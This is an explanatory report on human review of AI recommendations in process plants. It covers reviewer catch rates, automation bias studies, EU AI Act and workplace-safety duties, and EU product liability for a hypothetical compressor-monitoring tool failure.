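Several people, including an operator, a shift lead and a supervisor, went along with the second restart at Marshall. Their agreement added little because they all relied on the same analyst.

Suppose a reviewer misses one wrong output in ten. If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, the pair misses only one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer follows the first in eight cases out of ten and works independently in the other two, the pair misses 8.2 percent (0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)), or about one in twelve. The company has then doubled the cost of its review for little benefit. It would do better to show the second reviewer the raw readings before the first reviewer's conclusion.

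The consent decree requires all three team members to agree before clearing an alarm, which is the more dangerous choice, but one member identifying a confirmed leak is enough to trigger a shutdown. This suits a pipeline because stopping one is usually safe. In a process where a sudden stop is hazardous, such as a reactor that needs continuous cooling, a second opinion on the shutdown is also worthwhile if there is time for one.

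The AI Act requires two people to confirm an output only for certain biometric identification systems. A company that wants a second signature at its plant has to write that rule itself.

### What to record

Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a shift change but did not require them to write it down. The night operator and one of the shift leads said nobody had told them about the evening's alarms. They therefore treated the morning's alarms as a new problem.

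Under the consent decree, each member of the alarm team records the type of alarm, the reason for clearing it and the procedure followed. They do this before their shift ends and give the record to their counterpart on the next one. Enbridge keeps these records for at least five years. Staff choose the entries from a menu, which is quick but makes it easy to select the usual explanation without thinking. Adding a line for evidence against the decision would make the record more useful.

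Enbridge must also investigate every case in which the rules required a shutdown and none took place, even if no oil escaped. A vice-president certifies compliance in reports to the regulator every six months. Such checks could have revealed that Enbridge habitually exceeded the ten-minute limit, long before a pipe burst.

The AI Act requires high-risk tools to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the plant company to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The logs record what the tool did but may not record why the engineer agreed. Six months is also short for machinery. If nobody opens a compressor for a year, the company may have deleted the log before anyone can check whether the tool was right about the bearing. Another reason to decide in advance how long to keep review records is that they can become evidence after an accident.

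### Duties for tools outside the high-risk class

Articles 14 and 26 do not cover tools outside the high-risk class, and they do not apply directly to AI for machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for other regulated products if the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the plant company's duties under that article remain.

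The efficiency version of the compressor tool is probably not high-risk, but the storage company still has some duties under the AI Act. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, taking into account the staff's experience and the context in which they use the tool. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

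The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work, which member states have put into national law, requires employers to assess the risks to their workers and take preventive measures. Employers must also train workers when introducing new technology, consult them about its effects on safety, and consider a worker's capabilities before assigning a task. An employer that relies on an engineer to catch dangerous recommendations should therefore be able to show that the engineer can do so.

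The directive also requires that workers be able to take appropriate steps themselves if there is serious and imminent danger and they cannot reach their superior. The employer may not penalise them for this unless they were careless or negligent. For a control-room operator, this rule is more useful than the stop button in Article 14 because it applies to any such danger, whether or not AI is involved.

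Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, including onshore underground gas stores, also come under the Seveso III Directive of 2012. Their safety management system must cover responsibilities, training, operating procedures, alarm management and planned modifications to the plant. A tool that changes how staff respond to alarms belongs in that system.

None of these laws specifies how an engineer should review an AI output. If the tool is high-risk, an inspector can cite an explicit duty to assign competent people to oversee it. For other tools, the inspector has to show that the employer's risk assessment called for a review and that the review the employer set up was inadequate.

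### How much risk reduction a reviewer can provide

In layer of protection analysis, process engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. *Layer of Protection Analysis*, a 2001 handbook from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety, normally assumes that a person fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. Even this rate assumes a simple, well-documented action, a clear signal and enough time.

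IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, leads to a similar limit. A company may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a safeguard in its ordinary control system, unless it designs and manages that safeguard to the standard's requirements for safety systems. Operators usually receive their alarms through the ordinary control system, so the limit covers their response too. The safeguard must also be independent of whatever caused the problem.

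For illustration, the optimiser that sets the pressure in a vessel might recommend a dangerous pressure once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If an engineer who checks the recommendation against independent evidence fails to stop it one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the expected frequency of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

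Now suppose the engineer checks the recommendation only on the optimiser's own screen. The error that produced the bad recommendation also makes the screen look normal, so the engineer provides no protection. The frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

Real reviewers often fall between these cases, checking independently on some days and accepting the AI's recommendation unchecked on others. If they check nine in ten wrong recommendations and miss one in ten of those they check, they let through 19 percent of wrong recommendations (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1).

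| How often the engineer makes an independent check | Chance that the review fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.19 | 0.00019 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.00055 |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Skipping one check in ten almost doubles the frequency of accidents. A safety calculation that credits the check with the full tenfold reduction therefore assumes that people almost never skip it. Enbridge's control room did not follow its ten-minute rule that consistently.

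The tenfold figure is a convention for alarms. A review of recommendations may justify a smaller one, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a bad recommendation looks like the good ones before it. A company that cannot show how often its reviewers catch errors should leave the review out of the calculation. If it still needs the factor of ten, it can add an automatic shutdown that has its own pressure sensor and fails no more than one time in ten.

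### The guidance on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies and their partners is voluntary. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), its four principles are that companies should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use in the plant is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and safety.

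Two of the dangers that CISA and ASD's ACSC single out affect the design of a review. One is drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the process. An engineer who learned to trust a tool last year may still trust it after its accuracy has declined, so the company should recheck the tool regularly, especially after changing the plant. The other danger is that people bypass safety processes. Enbridge's staff did this without AI when they used a draft procedure to exceed the ten-minute limit, and a tool that produces convincing reasons for an exception would make it easier.

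The agencies' advice against using language models for safety decisions also applies to the review itself. An engineer can safely use an assistant to find the compressor's surge curve or draft a record for the engineer to correct. The company should not use it to tell the operator that an alarm is false. Like the analyst at Marshall, it would be offering a fluent explanation that busy people accept, although nobody has authorized it to decide. The company also should not count a language model as the second reviewer, particularly if it reads the same data as the tool under review.

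### The state of standards on human oversight

Europe does not yet have a finished official standard on how to oversee an AI tool. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once a harmonised standard is in force, the tool of a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Until then, each provider has to justify its own interpretation of Article 14.

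More standards should follow. The European Union now requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product-safety laws together. The international bodies ISO and IEC have also begun work on ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight.

Older standards on alarms already cover much of what a reviewer needs. API RP 1130, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for pipeline leak detection, recommends that companies evaluate every alarm individually and not assume it has the same cause as earlier ones. It also notes that too many alarms can make staff complacent. The edition that NTSB cites dates from 2007, three years before the Marshall spill, so this advice was already available. A new standard on AI oversight will need to be easier to enforce than API RP 1130 was.

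### A review procedure for the compressor

At the gas storage site, a written procedure for reviewing the tool's recommendation to lower the load and do maintenance earlier could be short. The time limit and loads below are illustrative.

1. The reliability engineer reviews the recommendation. A named deputy does so at night and at weekends, after passing the same test on bearing faults and surge.
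2. Before reading the tool's explanation, the engineer gets a handheld vibration reading and the oil temperature, and checks the proposed load against the surge limit at the store's current pressure.
3. The engineer has four hours. If there is no decision by then, the operator reduces the load from 90 to 80 percent, half the recommended cut, provided that this is also clear of surge, and calls the on-call manager.
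4. The operator may stop the compressor at any time without asking anyone.
5. The engineer can accept a lower load alone if it is clear of surge. Dismissing a warning about the bearing takes a second engineer, who sees the readings before hearing the first engineer's opinion.
6. The engineer records the decision, the readings and any evidence against it, and tells the next shift about anything unresolved.

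The company keeps the record at least until a fitter next opens the compressor. The engineer then adds a note on the bearing's actual condition.

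## Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

The storage company now has a written review procedure, but it does not yet know how often its engineers would stop a wrong recommendation. It needs to measure both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and the wrongful-rejection rate, which is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. Neither figure means much alone, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

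The company should also record how long each review takes. It should compare the final decisions with those the tool and the engineer would each have made alone, because the review may not have contributed to a good result.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and 40 are wrong. If the engineers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones and reject 5 percent of the good ones, they stop 24 errors, let 16 through, and reject 48 of the 960 good recommendations.

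A company that accepted every recommendation would have made 40 wrong decisions. With the review it makes 64 (16 + 48). The review would reduce wrong decisions only if the engineers rejected fewer than 2.5 percent of the good recommendations. If the engineers would have made 100 wrong decisions without the tool, the company could truthfully report that the tool had helped them, and never notice that their review had made the results worse than the tool's alone.

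Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the wrongful-rejection rate. H is the average loss from following a wrong output, G the average value of a good one, and t the cost of one review. The review pays for itself when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × r × G + t

At €60 an hour, an engineer's ten-minute review costs €10. If a good recommendation is worth €200, the right-hand side comes to €19.60, so the review is worth doing when following a wrong recommendation costs more than about €817 on average. An afternoon of wasted steam may cost less than that, but a damaged compressor costs far more.

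If the supplier improves the tool until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the threshold rises to about €3,300. The engineers still reject nearly 50 good recommendations, but they now stop only six bad ones. The company might then review only the recommendations that could cause expensive or dangerous damage.

### How many planted errors a test needs

These calculations require knowing which recommendations were wrong. The company learns whether a bearing was worn when a fitter opens the compressor, but if an engineer rejects a lower load, nobody sees what that load would have done. The company can avoid this problem by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the engineers stop. It also needs a safeguard that cancels any planted recommendation before an operator can act on it.

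Estimating a catch rate is like estimating support for a party from an opinion poll. For a rate c and a margin of error d, at the usual 95 percent confidence, the number of planted errors is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

With a catch rate of 60 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 92. For a margin of 5 points, n is about 369. The tool makes 40 errors by itself in a year, which would give a margin of 15 points even if the company could identify them all. Collecting 92 such errors would take 2,300 recommendations.

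The company uses the 92 errors to measure the catch rate of the whole team. If six engineers share them, each sees about 15, so the company knows each engineer's catch rate only to within 25 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank them.

A company that wants to claim its review reduces risk tenfold has to show that reviewers catch at least 90 percent of errors. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they must catch all of 29 planted errors, or at least 45 out of 46.

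The kinds of errors in the test matter as much as how many there are. An average catch rate of 60 percent might combine 95 percent for frozen sensors with 25 percent for loads set without regard to the surge limit. Some test cases should contain no alert, such as the records of a real bearing failure that the tool missed. Otherwise the company measures only how well its engineers judge the advice they receive.

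Planting errors also changes what the test measures. Adding 92 to a year of 1,000 recommendations triples the share that are wrong, from 4 to 12 percent, and engineers who see errors that often will probably look harder. The company can instead spread the test over several years or run it in separate sessions with old data from the plant. In separate sessions, the engineers know they are being tested, so the result is closer to their best performance than to their usual performance.

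### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Few studies have measured how often real industrial staff catch wrong AI outputs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) did so at a Siemens electronics factory. All available workers on one shift took part, and each inspected 200 product images for defects within 35 minutes, for a total of 9,600 inspections. An AI gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. A comparison group saw only this score, while the other group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where the AI suspects a defect.

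Workers with only the score overruled 86.4 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, and those with the heatmap overruled 96.9 percent. The heatmap group also followed correct predictions more often (98.6 against 93.5 percent). The researchers measured overall performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless products. The AI alone achieved 95.6 percent, workers with only the score 88.6 percent and workers with heatmaps 96.3 percent. Siemens would have had better results from the AI alone than from workers with only the score, while workers with heatmaps slightly improved on the AI.

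In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The heatmap again raised overall accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for the AI alone. But the catch rate fell from 57.7 to 50.8 percent. The heatmap made radiologists more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy rose because the AI was usually right.

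The table applies the measured rates to the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier example.

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs caught (of 40) | Wrong outputs let through | Good outputs rejected (of 960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative engineers | 24 | 16 | 48 |
| Siemens workers, score only | 35 | 5 | 62 |
| Siemens workers, heatmap | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Radiologists, score only | 23 | 17 | 265 |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 20 | 20 | 172 |

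The radiologists' many rejections are partly deliberate, because missing a lesion is worse than suspecting one that is not there.

The most likely reason for the difference in catch rates is how easily each group could check the AI. A factory worker can see whether a component is missing by comparing the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product, but a shadow on an X-ray remains ambiguous even after a heatmap points to it. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on AI software auditors, reports the same pattern from earlier research, in which explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone and can otherwise increase it. A compressor tool that highlights part of a vibration signal resembles the X-ray case because the engineer cannot see the bearing, though a handheld reading makes it more like the factory case by giving the engineer something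 to compare with the output.

### AI support in a simulated control room

The experiments closest to process-plant work used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 participants into four groups and analysed results for 87. The first group had unranked alarms, the second had ranked alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had both plus an AI that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

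Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes until a field operator could repair the cooling.

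The AI helped a great deal with the first two faults. The average time before participants took manual control fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the first and from 267 to 63 seconds in the second. Participants with the AI also restored the pressure faster. But in the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

The AI may still have helped in the flood, because an experiment with 21 people in each group can reliably detect only differences in error rate of more than 40 percentage points. The group with ranked alarms did make fewer errors in the flood, and the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance even if the ranking had no effect.

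During the tasks, researchers also asked participants about the state of the plant. Those with the AI did worse, although they did not rate their own awareness lower. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues report that participants with the AI had smaller pupils, and interpret this as a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference. A lower load is good if it leaves people free to think, but it could also mean that participants had stopped following the plant.

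These measures show how quickly people can act on helpful advice, not how often they catch wrong advice. An operator who takes manual control in 63 seconds after good advice might act just as quickly on bad advice.

### Staff who override algorithms

Field experiments on overrides come mostly from commerce, where a company can randomise decisions that put only money at risk.

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which on the whole made packing slower. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for the departures. Sometimes workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they were unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly.

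The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjust its instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. The new version produced better results than leaving workers to correct the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

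A plant company can use the same distinction if its engineers record why they reject recommendations. If they keep rejecting a recommended load of 73 percent because the controller moves in steps of five, the supplier should round the recommendation. If they reject it because the model lacks a surge limit, the supplier should add one.

Overrides that draw on private knowledge can still be bad on average. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants might know things missing from the data. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profit. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries at the online fashion retailer Zalando. They blocked only the staff price proposals that an algorithm expected to do worst, and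 results improved on average. The experiment shows that a company can identify bad overrides, but not that overrides are bad in general.

An average can also hide a few very good reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied American judges who decide on bail with the help of a risk algorithm. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did at least as well as the algorithm. A company that finds such people among its engineers should ask what they look at before it changes the rules for everyone.

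### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 earlier experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. Industrial tools have improved since then, so more plants may now have reviewers who are less accurate than the tool.

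Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and their findings suggest that the experiments themselves were part of the problem. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants which of their answers were right.

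The re-analysis measures, in standard deviations, how much better or worse people and AI performed together than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.31 worse when people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, and 0.3 better when they received both, though the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. Feedback plausibly helps because someone who never learns the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. But none of the studies varied feedback at random, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

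In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a language-model assistant for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The assistant made the work feel easier and saved time on the simpler tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. A reviewer with a chat assistant may therefore finish sooner without catching more wrong outputs.

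### Automation bias and distrust in plant records

Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Most experiments measure only errors of commission, which are easier to set up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public, found that people abandoned their first answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. It did not measure errors of omission.

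Experts also accept wrong AI outputs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led an expert to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

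The opposite fault is unjustified distrust, rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. False alarms are a common cause. In a plant where four alarms in five give no useful information, some distrust is reasonable. It becomes a fault only if it continues after the tool has improved.

Both faults leave traces in plant records, though each trace can have an innocent explanation.

An acceptance rate near 100 percent is the best-known sign that reviewers are missing errors. In the example with 1,000 recommendations and 40 errors, if engineers accepted 99.5 percent, they would reject only five and so catch at most 12.5 percent of the errors. A lower acceptance rate is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. Figliè and colleagues list several tests for excessive reliance, including whether people accept more recommendations than the tool gets right. The engineers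 in the example pass this test because they accept 92.8 percent of recommendations from a tool that is right 96 percent of the time, but they still miss 40 percent of the errors.

Review times of a few seconds are suspicious if the procedure requires a measurement. An engineer cannot fetch a handheld meter, walk to the compressor and take a reading in eight seconds. But the Siemens workers took about five seconds an image, and those with heatmaps caught nearly every error, because everything they needed was on the screen. The company should work out the shortest time in which someone could do the check properly, then look for reviews that took less.

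Overrides may also cluster by shift. Suppose four shift teams each receive 250 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the engineers reject 72 in total. If only chance were at work, each team would reject about 18, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 26. A team with 40 rejections may have a supervisor who dislikes the tool, or it may work at night, when the plant runs in a state that the model handles badly. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations. If the team rejects more recommendations than the others but catches no more of the planted errors, distrust is the more likely explanation.

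Many plants lack the data to measure whether reviewers catch wrong outputs. Amazu and colleagues point out that control systems log manual interventions but companies rarely analyse these records. They also note that one gas producer's system recorded data in a way that made useful measures hard to extract. A company should therefore plan, before it installs a tool, to record when the engineer opened a recommendation, which readings they looked at, what they decided and why.

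### Which remedies work

Suppliers often offer a confidence display, such as "87 percent likely", but the evidence that it helps is weak. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither confidence figures nor explanations were enough by themselves to make people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. A confidence display will also make review worse if it is poorly calibrated, for example if the tool is right in only 70 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent confidence. The plant company can check calibration from its own records before it shows the figures to anyone.

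Better evidence supports asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Recording a judgement first takes longer, so it suits a maintenance decision better than an alarm with five minutes' warning. It also gives the company a continuous record of how well its engineers do without the AI, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

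With that record, the company can calculate the weight of advice, a measure that Rosbach and colleagues explain. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first judgement. If the engineer would have set the compressor at 85 percent, the tool recommends 70 and the engineer settles on 76, the weight is 9/15, or 0.6. Zero means the engineer ignored the tool, and one means they adopted its figure. No single value is correct, but the weight should be higher when the tool is right than when it is wrong. If it is the same in both cases, the engineer is compromising between the two figures instead of checking the tool's.

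*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 Americans checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had the extra work of entering the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

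If reviewers in a plant could accept a recommendation with one click but had to fill in a long form to reject it, the result would probably be the same. That does little harm where accepting is the safe choice, as with the storage company's bearing warnings, because the only consequence is a few needless inspections.

In the same experiment, people's existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. A company could reasonably want at least one sceptic among its reviewers. However, these were online participants checking tables, and an engineer's scepticism may come from experience of a particular tool rather than a general view of AI.

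Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it, but the case for this is indirect. They give engineers prompt feedback, which the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues links to better results. Without them, an engineer may wait a year to find out whether a judgement about a bearing was right. The company has to tell engineers soon afterwards which errors they missed and what would have revealed them. If it uses the results to discipline people, they will learn to reject anything doubtful, which will raise both the catch rate and the number of wrongful rejections.

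### Experienced staff and rare events

Most participants in the formaldehyde experiments were chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25. They knew the process but had not spent years in a control room. Experience might make real operators safer, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But it might also lead operators to explain every alarm the same way, as it did at Enbridge, a habit students have not had time to form.

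The simulated faults also began a minute into each session, when all the participants were expecting something to happen. An operator in a real plant may watch a stable process for months. An experiment of an hour or two can't show how carefully that operator reads a recommendation after 199 good ones, or whether they would reject it at four in the morning if that meant waking a manager.

The catch rate is harder to measure for rare errors. If a tool recommends something dangerous once in ten years, the company will never collect 92 natural examples, so it has to estimate the rate from planted errors. An engineer who catches all of those may still miss an error that nobody thought to plant, so the company should add cases from accidents and near misses at other sites as it learns of them.

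## Claims by people who are injured

Some months after the gas storage company adopts its review procedure, the compressor tool recommends postponing maintenance from week 12 to week 20. The vibration sensor has frozen and keeps sending the same low reading, which the tool takes for a healthy bearing. The reliability engineer accepts the new date on screen and skips the handheld reading that the procedure requires. In week 16 the bearing fails. The separate shutdown device stops the compressor, but a broken seal has already sprayed hot oil over a contractor who is painting pipework nearby. The contractor's medical costs, lost earnings and pain come to €1,000,000. (All the facts and figures are illustrative.)

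The contractor can claim against both the software supplier and the storage company. The supplier is liable if its product was defective, even if the supplier was careful, while the storage company is normally liable only if it was negligent. Whichever pays can then try to recover part of the money from the other.

### The new product liability directive

On 9 December 2026, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), replaces the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's official summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*.

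The old law still applies to earlier products. If the storage company installed the tool in 2025 and the accident happens in 2028, the contractor has to rely on the old law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. A later change to the tool could bring it under the new law, because the preamble treats software as newly supplied when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

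Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many have been slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's justice ministry published a draft only on 23 October (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026), and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, although it is outside the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

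If a country misses the deadline, the contractor cannot rely on the directive itself against a private supplier. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that is not enough, the contractor can try to claim compensation from the state for implementing the directive late.

### Whether the tool is a product or a service

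Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a machine at the site or in a supplier's cloud, and an AI provider counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover services as such, so the contractor's lawyer has to show that the supplier provided software rather than a monitoring service.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes distinguishing products from services by asking who mainly uses the software. The institute, an independent association of European lawyers, suggests looking at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who supplies the input and who checks the output. The storage company chose the compressor tool, its sensors supply the data and its engineer checks the recommendations, so the tool is probably a product. If the supplier's own analysts studied the data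 and sent the company a monthly report, the supplier would be using the software itself to provide a service.

Even then, the contractor might have a claim. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU Court of Justice held a hospital owner liable for a defective fluid that it had made and used in treating a patient. The institute suggests that a service provider could also be liable for defective software that it developed for its own use, though it warns that the court may not extend the ruling that far. The same reasoning could apply to a storage company that builds its own tool, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a supplier's tool without the supplier's consent and then puts it into service.

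If the compressor's maker supplied the tool as part of the machine, or agreed to its connection, the tool is also a component of the compressor. The contractor could then claim the full amount from the compressor's maker as well as from the software supplier.

### Whether a wrong recommendation is mere information

The supplier may argue that it sold only information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. The examples given there are media files and e-books. The supplier can also cite the *Krone* judgment of June 2021.

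An Austrian newspaper column recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain, when it should have said two to five minutes. One reader removed it after about three hours, when a toxic skin reaction was causing severe pain. *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault.

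Some lawyers conclude that *Krone* excludes every product whose main function is to provide information. Van Staalduinen (2024) disagrees in *European Product Liability for AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. He argues that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas decision-support software produces its own, so the advice can be an inherent characteristic of the software. Product liability also covers alarms, even though their main function is to provide information. The final directive supports this argument because it requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so.

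The European Law Institute likewise separates information that software displays from information that it generates. If the compressor tool opened the manufacturer's manual at a page with a misprinted maintenance interval, it would resemble the newspaper, and the contractor would probably have no product claim against the software supplier. The recommendation to wait until week 20 is different because the tool calculated it. The institute would treat software that chooses badly among existing sources the same way as that recommendation, for example an assistant that finds three versions of a site procedure and shows the engineer the outdated one.

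The distinction makes sense because the supplier controls how its model calculates a date but not what someone else printed in a manual. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

### What makes the tool defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the engineer or the contractor. The factors they consider include the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale.

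A wrong recommendation does not by itself prove a defect. The public can expect a bearing monitor to detect that its sensor has sent exactly the same value for weeks, so the contractor has a good case. The case would be much weaker if the bearing had failed from a crack that no vibration monitor could have detected. Between these extremes, a court would have to decide how many missed failures are too many, because the directive sets no threshold. The European Law Institute notes that lawyers still disagree about whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

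Van Staalduinen proposes that courts treat a dangerous pattern that a model learned from its data as a manufacturing defect, like contamination in a batch of food. The contractor could then argue that the trained model itself is defective, without having to show that the developers made a poor design choice. A wrong output would be strong evidence of such a defect but would not be enough to prove it alone. The directive itself does not divide defects into types.

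The supplier cannot avoid liability just by printing "an engineer must check every recommendation" in the manual. According to the preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes users make through lack of concentration. A specific instruction carries more weight. If the manual required a handheld reading before every postponement, a court could consider that when deciding how much safety the software alone had to provide.

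The supplier also has two defences. It can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, unless the cause was an update or other software still under its control. A supplier that retrains the compressor tool in its own cloud will therefore rarely succeed with this defence. It can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the supplier knew, and engineers have known about frozen sensors for decades. Member states may exclude this second defence in certain cases.

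### Evidence and presumptions

The contractor has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the supplier has most of the evidence. Once the contractor has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. This could include the model's test results, its alarm settings and the raw sensor data. The court can require the supplier to compile the material into an understandable document and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees them.

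The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the contractor sues only the supplier, national procedural law determines whether the storage company must hand over its record of the engineer's review.

Courts must presume that the tool was defective if the supplier fails to disclose evidence, if the tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble's example is a product without the logging function that the law requires. A supplier that wrongly treats a high-risk tool as exempt under the EU AI Act, and so leaves out the required logs, could make the contractor's case easier. If the contractor proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

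The presumption most useful to people injured by complex software applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a source of such complexity and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI works. The supplier can rebut all these presumptions. "Likely" has no numerical definition, so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

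### Causation through the engineer's decision

The frozen sensor contributed to the oil spray only indirectly, by leading the tool to recommend a later date, which the engineer then accepted. The supplier will argue that the engineer's decision caused the accident.

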